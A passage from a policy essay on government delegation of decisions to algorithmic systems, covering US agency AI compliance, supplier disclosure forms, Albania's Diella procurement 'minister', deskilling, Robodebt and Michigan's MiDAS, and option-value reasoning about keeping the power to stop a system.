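| Had identified no high-impact systems | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
| Had neither replied nor published an update | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security |

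NASA is in two rows because it said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that neither the monitoring plan nor the independent review was finished.

Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence that the deadline had some effect. It filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems in use, including tools that help review colonoscopies, and either retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. If those four could not meet the requirements, the rule worked as intended. But FedScoop does not give the reasons, and a system moved back to pre-deployment can be deployed again.

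Reclassification is harder to judge. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. That may well be right, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about somebody's rights. But an agency that classifies a system as high-impact has to do the extra work itself, which gives it a reason not to.

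The Department of Homeland Security, perhaps the agency with the most at stake, published no update. It runs ATLAS, which selects naturalised Americans for review, and Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people by photographing their faces. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse, because agencies had known the deadline for a year. They had also been working on broadly similar rules since March 2024.

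FedScoop found very few waivers. One covers a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that draws lessons from old documents. The Department of Energy waived the tool's independent review, even though it had classified the tool as not high-impact and so didn't need a waiver. The low number could mean that agencies are complying, or that they find it easier to reclassify a system than to publicly justify a waiver and renew it every year.

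Even the agencies in the first row have shown only that they filled in their forms or said they complied. FedScoop compared their statements with their inventories but did not check the tests.

The EU has no comparable record yet, because legislators postponed the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights until December 2027. An agency that signs a contract now without securing the right to see its supplier's test results may be unable to get them when the duty begins.

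### What suppliers disclose

An agency that buys a system can't assess it properly without information from the supplier. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly state and local governments in the US, asks suppliers to complete a "FactSheet" of 23 open-ended questions about how their product works, what data they trained it on and how well it performs. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or use them (*Disclosure or Marketing?*, 2026).

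Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images", without saying of what. Performance results were missing from 21 FactSheets, 18 of which mentioned a measure of performance without giving a number. Where suppliers reported a figure, they often didn't say what they had tested on, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

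The benefits agency's supplier could truthfully write "95% accurate" on such a form, although only 14% of the system's flags would be right.

Part of the problem is that suppliers and governments want different things from the form. The coalition publishes many completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so suppliers treat them as advertisements. Several told the researchers they hoped to stand out from competitors or gain exposure. A supplier that admits its product makes more mistakes with older residents gives its rivals an advantage if they leave the question blank. The coalition's review mainly checks that the answers are complete. Some buyers also want little detail. One city official wanted to know only how the AI solved the problem, not how it worked.

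Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation. When a supplier writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", a buyer can ask who the reviewers are, what they see and how often they change the result. One official said that a supplier gave more honest answers once it trusted that the questions weren't a trap. The researchers partnered with the coalition, which might have biased them towards its form, but the scores they gave were unfavourable.

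The benefits agency should therefore treat the form as a list of questions to ask, and the contract should let the agency test the software on its own randomly chosen cases before paying. A supplier may have good commercial reasons not to publish its error rates, but it has much less reason to withhold them from a customer who has promised confidentiality.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania announced that it would delegate a power to an AI system before it had worked out what that power was. In January 2025 its government launched Diella, a chatbot that helped people use the state's online services. EUISS (2025) reports that on 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as his minister of state for artificial intelligence, in charge of overseeing public procurement. Bribery has long been a problem in Albanian procurement, and the country wants to join the European Union.

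The government's promises about AI in procurement changed during 2025 and 2026.

| When | What Rama promised |
|---|---|
| 2025 | A process with about 95% of it free of human contact, ready by the end of 2026 |
| September 2025 | Tenders that would be "100% incorruptible" |
| March 2026 | A finished reform by 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI that analyses risk and prepares documents, in a process that people can check manually |

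The first promise comes from JavaNews' *Rama* (2025), the second from DW and the third from NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026).

A year after Diella's appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency told reporters that the project was "still in development", according to ABC Color (2026). Officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, described Diella as an ordinary electronic service with a human face and a name.

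By then, the agency that built and runs Diella, the National Agency for the Information Society, was under investigation for corruption. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that the director and her deputy faced charges, though prosecutors had not indicted anyone. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone had used Diella for wrongdoing.

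The investigation weakens the argument that software makes tenders incorruptible, though it doesn't show that the software itself is corrupt. The argument is weaker because people still have to write the criteria a system uses to compare bids and maintain the system. If Diella had been choosing the winners in 2025, an agency whose leaders now face charges of rigging tenders would have been responsible for both tasks.

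It was also unclear who would answer for a bad decision. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quotes a decree of 19 September 2025 in which Rama takes responsibility for establishing and running the virtual ministry. But ABC Color reports that the government never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. A company that loses a tender needs to know whose decision it is challenging, which may not be clear from the decree.

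The appointment also led to a lawsuit, a smaller effect that somebody could have prevented by first asking Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the government used for Diella. She sued in April 2026. She says she agreed to represent an online assistant and learned from the television news that she had become a minister. The government denies misusing her likeness.

Prime Minister Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement on 17 November 2026, according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). He also announced a second system, Gjoni, which will work alongside Diella. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risk and prepare documents, and Rama promised that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process manually, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". Yet in 24 Orë's *Rama*, he says he dreams of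 a procurement process run entirely by AI, which he admits is complicated.

An assessor would ask different questions about software that analyses risk and software that chooses the winner, because their powers are very different. She might test whether risk-analysis software flags new companies more often than established ones. If the software chooses the winner, she would also need to know who hears an appeal and whether the losing bidder can see how the system scored the bids. She couldn't do either in September 2025, because the AI minister had no specification.

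An early announcement can also make the assessment harder to act on. Once a prime minister has promised tenders without human contact, an official who recommends a human check is asking him to back down publicly. Rama did back down, to his credit. A defender could also say the slow progress has protected bidders, since no evidence has emerged that anyone lost a contract because of Diella. But the government could have promised manual checks from the start if it had asked what a losing bidder would want.

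### Who scores, who publishes, who can refuse

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst explains in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) why rules requiring these assessments are hard to enforce. An assessment depends on knowledge that only a system's builders have, so a regulator must rely on their cooperation. Selbst writes mainly about private companies, which want to make money and avoid lawsuits, and a frank list of possible harms could help somebody sue them. He therefore expects companies to do less to reduce harm early on than the rules intend, but thinks that even imperfect records could help governments write better rules later.

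Public agencies have their own reasons to go easy on themselves, such as savings that a minister has already counted. Suppose that classifying a system as high-impact would cost its managers four months of extra work. They could classify it as low-impact instead, and an auditor checks one system in 20. If the auditor catches them, the project loses *d* months. Managers who care only about speed will choose the wrong classification unless

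0.05 × *d* > 4,

which means a delay of more than 80 months. No government would shelve a project for nearly seven years over a wrong answer on a form. If the auditor checked half of all systems, a delay of just over eight months would be enough. Most officials care about more than speed, and many would classify the system honestly anyway. But it would be simpler to have someone outside the project decide how much assessment it needs.

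Publication helps because outsiders can check the answers. But people who write for the public may write advertisements, as the FactSheets show. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing a fixed set of numbers, including how many honest people the system flags, and keeping the supplier's technical details in a confidential annex.

The power to refuse a system matters most when the person who holds it is in a position to use it. In Amsterdam, the official responsible for social affairs had said in advance that he would not accept discrimination, and he stopped Smart Check, the city's welfare software, after its pilot. This is the clearest case so far of a government dropping a system because of what it learned by assessing it. The benefits agency could also set conditions before a pilot, for example that it will stop unless at least a third of the flags are right. In the system it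 is considering, 14% are right, so the director would have to justify continuing, which is harder than justifying stopping.

### Improvements that leave no trace

Supporters of assessment can fairly object that public records miss much of its value. An assessment question about disabled claimants may prompt an engineer to remove a harmful rule, and the final form will describe only the improved system. If a manager drops a bad idea after one meeting, it never appears in a public register. Amsterdam's developers removed age from their model because an advisory council objected, and few people would know this if journalists hadn't investigated the project.

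This is plausible, but an agency could use the same argument to defend a form that changed nothing. Canada could test the argument with little effort. Departments there answer the questionnaire twice but have to publish only the second set of answers. If they published both, anyone could see what had changed between the start of design and the launch. They would have to publish the individual answers, because a department can lower its total score without changing the software.

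Two sets of answers would still not prove that the questionnaire caused the changes, because developers also improve their systems for other reasons. A government with 40 similar projects could test this by randomly choosing 20 for a full assessment at the design stage and waiting until just before launch to assess the other 20. A year later, investigators who didn't know which project was in which group would check a random sample of decisions from each. If the systems assessed early had wrongly refused fewer people, the early assessments would have been worthwhile, even if nobody could trace the improvement to a particular meeting.

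## Can a delegation be reversed, and how to weigh one that cannot

A project is still easy to change at the design stage, but that is when people know least about what it will do. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can control a new technology but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, one reason for the delay is that people and institutions adjust to a technology, and those who come to depend on it resist any change.

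Collingridge's dilemma doesn't fit every case. Some Australian officials knew before Robodebt began that it would create false debts, so ignorance of the effects was not the main obstacle there. Software can also be easier to alter than a dam. When an agency has difficulty ending its use of software, the cause is usually what it has already given up or built around the software.

### What makes a delegation hard to undo

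An agency that switches off its software may no longer have the staff to do the work itself. World Socialist Web Site (2017), a partisan outlet, cites a state auditor's report on Michigan's unemployment agency, which laid off 400 workers in 2013, the year it launched its MiDAS software. The auditor later found that the agency was answering only about 10% of calls for help.

The remaining staff may also have forgotten how to do the work. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, 2023) studied an accounting firm that had used software for seven years to track how its clients' assets lost value and to prepare the related tax forms. After the firm dropped the software to simplify its computer systems, three experienced accountants said they were struggling to do the task by hand, and the staff had to laboriously relearn it. The software had removed their need to practise, which weakened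 their skills and made them more dependent on it.

The evidence concerns one firm and consists of interviews with 16 people, some of them at the software's supplier, rather than tests of skill before and after. An earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), also cites research in which automation did not reduce skills, or replaced old skills with new ones. According to the paper, a loss of skill can stay hidden for as long as the software works.

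Medical studies have measured performance directly, with mixed results. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of doctors who used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. After they began using it routinely, their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other things may have changed in that time, so Sánchez treats the drop as a signal rather than proof.

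Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI, and found no clear loss of skill. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. But the margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%, and each doctor had used the AI for only 69 to 312 examinations. The doctors also kept doing colonoscopies themselves, whereas the accountants had stopped doing their task. The benefits agency should therefore worry most about work that its officials would no longer do at all.

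An agency can have trouble with old records whenever it changes systems. Gongwer, a Michigan political news service, found through records requests that MiDAS lacked access to older case files, which caused problems for claimants and employers. The benefits agency could have the same trouble when it leaves a system. If the file contains only "risk 0.83", an official who takes over the case won't know why the payments stopped.

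An agency can also come to depend on its supplier for knowledge of the task. The accounting firm's supplier sold accounting advice along with the software, so a customer that cancelled could lose the only people who still knew the work well. Taking a power away from software can be much easier than removing the software. Michigan stopped its automatic fraud rulings in August 2015, but it was still using MiDAS seven years later, when the agency's director promised changes to the "decade-old" system.

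Laws and budgets can also make a delegation hard to reverse. If parliament requires decisions within two days because software can manage that, officials who take over will miss the deadline and break the law. The Australian government had already budgeted for the savings it expected from Robodebt, so stopping the scheme meant finding the money elsewhere. Legal commitments can also protect a reversal. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a court settlement that codified the practices the agency had adopted after it ended automatic rulings.

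Switching a system off does not undo the harm it has already done. Michigan Public reported in 2020 that some of MiDAS's victims, whose wages and tax refunds the state had seized, were still waiting for compensation. The State of Michigan (2022) announced its US$20 million settlement more than seven years after the automatic rulings stopped. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, about 3,000 people shared it, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

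The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, distinguishes two meanings of "irreversible". One is a loss of flexibility, as when an agency's trained staff leave and it takes time to hire new ones. The other is the loss of something that nothing can replace, such as a family member who dies by suicide.

The amount of harm also depends on how long a system runs after people begin to complain. Fraud claims at Michigan's agency spiked immediately after MiDAS launched in October 2013, and the agency had established nearly 27,000 cases by the following year, according to Metro Times. The automatic rulings continued for 11 months after consultants reported problems with the data. By the time they stopped, a lawsuit was pending and a legal-aid project had so many requests that it had stopped taking new clients, Michigan Public reported. Robodebt lasted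 longer. Complaints were public by January 2017, but the department kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, almost three years later and five years after an official had objected in writing.

### What an open choice is worth

Economists can estimate the value of being able to stop. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in a separate paper that year, studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A government that preserves the land now can still build later, when it knows more about what the land is worth, but if it builds now, it can't use what it learns. Comparing only the average benefits of building and preserving leaves out this advantage of waiting.

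The benefits agency can apply the same idea to its system over ten years. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the system works and is worth 10 a year to the public (in millions of euros, say), and a 10% chance that it is harmful and costs 60 a year. For simplicity, a benefit in year ten counts as much as one in year one.

| What the agency does | If the system works | If it is harmful | Expected value |
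|---|---|---|---|
| Launches and can never stop | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 × −60 = −600 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30 |
| Launches, and always recognises and stops a harmful system after a year | 100 | −60 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 60 = 84 |
| Launches, but recognises a harmful system only half the time | 100 | Half of −60 plus half of −600 = −330 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 330 = 57 |
| Runs a pilot on 5% of cases for a year, and always recognises a harmful system | 0.5 + 9 × 10 = 90.5 | 5% of −60 = −3 | 0.9 × 90.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 81.15 |

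The software is the same in every row. If the agency can stop it and always knows when to, the expected value rises from 30 to 84, a gain of 54.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If *X* is the uncertain value of going on and stopping is worth 0, the value of deciding later, with full knowledge, is

E[max(*X*, 0)] − max(E[*X*], 0),

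where E means the average over the possible outcomes. After the first year, nine more years are worth 90 if the system works and −540 if it is harmful. An agency that will know which it has can expect 0.9 × 90 = 81, because it will stop a harmful system. An agency that has to decide without knowing can expect 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 540 = 27. The difference is again 54. The formula never gives a negative number, and it doesn't assume that anyone dislikes risk.

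Assessing a system in use is therefore most valuable where the agency can reliably detect harm and stop the system. Each extra ten percentage points of detection adds 5.4 to the expected value, but only if someone can act on the result. If the agency always catches a harmful system but false alarms also lead it to abandon one working system in ten after the first year, the value falls from 84 to 75.9. Tests before launch matter most when the agency won't be able to stop the system later. A perfect test would raise the value to 90 in every case, a gain of 60 where the launch can never be undone and 6 where the agency would always stop a harmful system in time.

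The pilot seems slightly worse than a full launch that the agency can always stop, because it gives up most of the first year's benefit. But a full launch may destroy the ability to stop. During a pilot, officials still handle 95% of the cases and remember how to do so. If a pilot can be undone and a full launch never can, the pilot is worth 81.15 and the full launch 30. Even a pilot that revealed only 6% of harmful systems would then be slightly better than launching at once. A pilot may well reveal fewer harmful systems than a full launch would, because it can miss rare harms.

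Waiting may not help. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information about the future arrives whether or not anyone builds. This could be true for the agency if another country is already using the same software. Waiting a year for that country's results would be worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 if they settled the matter. If the agency learned nothing in that year, it would have nine years at an average of 3, or 27, which is less than the 30 from launching immediately. The agency can learn how its own recipients react only by using the system on some of them.

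OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that few studies have estimated this value for real decisions. One study of forests in Costa Rica found that it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The agency's figure of 54 is large because the example assumes a large harm.

### When the average misleads

The calculation assumes a 10% chance of harm, but the agency can't really know that figure. A launch that can never be undone breaks even when the chance is one in seven, about 14%, and at 15% its expected value is −5. Nobody could tell 10% from 15% by looking at a new system, so the calculation can't show whether to launch. If the agency can always recognise and stop a harmful system after a year, the launch is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 62.5%, so the agency can rely on a much rougher estimate.

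Very large losses make the problem worse. Suppose there is also a small chance that an attacker takes over the system in winter and cuts off everybody's payments, a loss of 100,000. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected value falls by 10, from 84 to 74. If it is 1 in 1,000, the expected value falls by 100, to −16. Ten years without such an attack would hardly help tell the two chances apart. Expected values also work best for people who make many similar bets. A government with 50 projects can make up for one failure, but it may have no second chance if it loses control of its institutions.

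An average can also hide who gains and who loses. Perhaps the 10 a year from a working system consists of 14 saved for taxpayers and 4 lost by honest people whose benefits the agency stops. The taxpayers hardly notice their gain, while some of the recipients lose their homes. The taxpayers could compensate the recipients and still gain, but often nobody makes them do it. If a loss to a recipient counts three times as much as a gain to a taxpayer, the yearly value falls from 10 to 2. Somebody has to choose that weight, and using the unweighted total means choosing a weight of one.

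### Three rules for deciding

In a cost-benefit analysis, officials add up a project's expected gains and losses and approve it if the gains are larger. They have to state their assumptions, and they can include the value of keeping a choice open. However, analysts tend to leave out whatever they can't put a number on. The agency can count the money it recovers, but it may have no figure for the families who stop claiming out of fear, so they count as zero.

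The precautionary principle gives more weight to unproven harms. The version that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, bars them from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require regulation unless the people who create a risk can prove that their activity is safe.

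Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version forbids every option, because doing nothing also creates risks. It would stop the benefits agency both from using the software and from keeping officials who wrongly suspend 6,000 honest people. A supporter could answer that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants a change. That would settle which option to choose, but it would protect harmful practices because they are old. The Rio version largely avoids Sunstein's objection because it requires only cost-effective measures. It would let the agency pay for a good appeals office before anyone had proved that the system causes evictions.

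Sunstein's own proposals are narrower. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argues that when regulators face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For the agency, that would mean paying for a pilot and a few trained officials even if they are never needed.

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. It gives three reasons: people sometimes underestimate how much a small chance of a huge loss matters, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody knows the probabilities.

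It is hard to say which worst cases should count. An opponent of automation can imagine software taking over a government, and a supporter can imagine officials missing an epidemic because they refused to use software. The principle also doesn't settle how much to spend on precautions. It is more useful for decisions such as whether to automate an army than for decisions about benefits, where the harm can be permanent for a family without threatening the whole country. The benefits agency's best guide is a cost-benefit analysis that includes the value of being able to stop and shows separately what recipients could lose.

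### How to keep the power to stop

Collingridge preferred small steps and low fixed costs, because a mistake then costs less to correct. Genus and Stirling add that he wanted debate about a technology to continue after it was introduced. Agencies can apply this advice to software, but Genus and Stirling criticise him for not explaining who counts as affected or how those people could influence the decision.

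A parliament can give the system's legal authority an expiry date, so that the system stops unless somebody makes the case for renewing it. Suppose the agency recognises a harmful system after a year only half the time, but a thorough review at the end of year three always does. The expiry date then raises the expected value from 57 to 78, because a harmful system missed after the first year causes a loss of 180 instead of 600. The supplier's contract should end on the same date, or the agency will have to keep paying for software it is no longer allowed to use. Renewal can easily become a formality, especially if nobody remembers how to work without the system. Parliament could therefore require new evidence each time, such as an independent investigation of randomly chosen suspensions.

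The agency can also hand over authority in stages. The software might start by choosing whom to phone, then recommend suspensions, first in one district and later nationwide. Each stage needs a result the software must achieve before it gets more power. If the plan contains only dates, the software will get more power whether or not it works.

A stop condition needs a number and a named person who has to act when the system reaches it. If Michigan had decided in advance to pause MiDAS and check 20 cases whenever fraud findings doubled within a month, the spike after launch might have exposed the problem within weeks. Pausing also limits the loss from a false alarm. In the agency's example, the loss from stopping a working system for a month is less than 1, while the loss from abandoning it after a year is 90. The rule should specify what happens to recipients during the pause, and the safest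 option is for the agency to keep paying them.

*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) argues that when software makes thousands of decisions faster than people can follow, oversight must be continuous because investigating afterwards is too late. It is a conceptual essay without data, but the agency's figures show why speed matters. A harmful system costs 60 if the agency takes a year to stop it and 5 if it takes a month.

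These measures work only if people can take over from the software. The agency could give its officials a random 5% of cases to investigate without the software, and switch the system off for a week each year so that they can practise. The manual cases would also allow a fair comparison with the software's decisions. The contract should require the supplier to hand over all records, with the reasons for each decision, in a form that officials can read without the supplier's product. If reviewing every flag takes about 35 people, 5% of the work keeps only two of them in practice. Those two couldn't replace the system on their own, but they could train others while the agency kept paying everyone.
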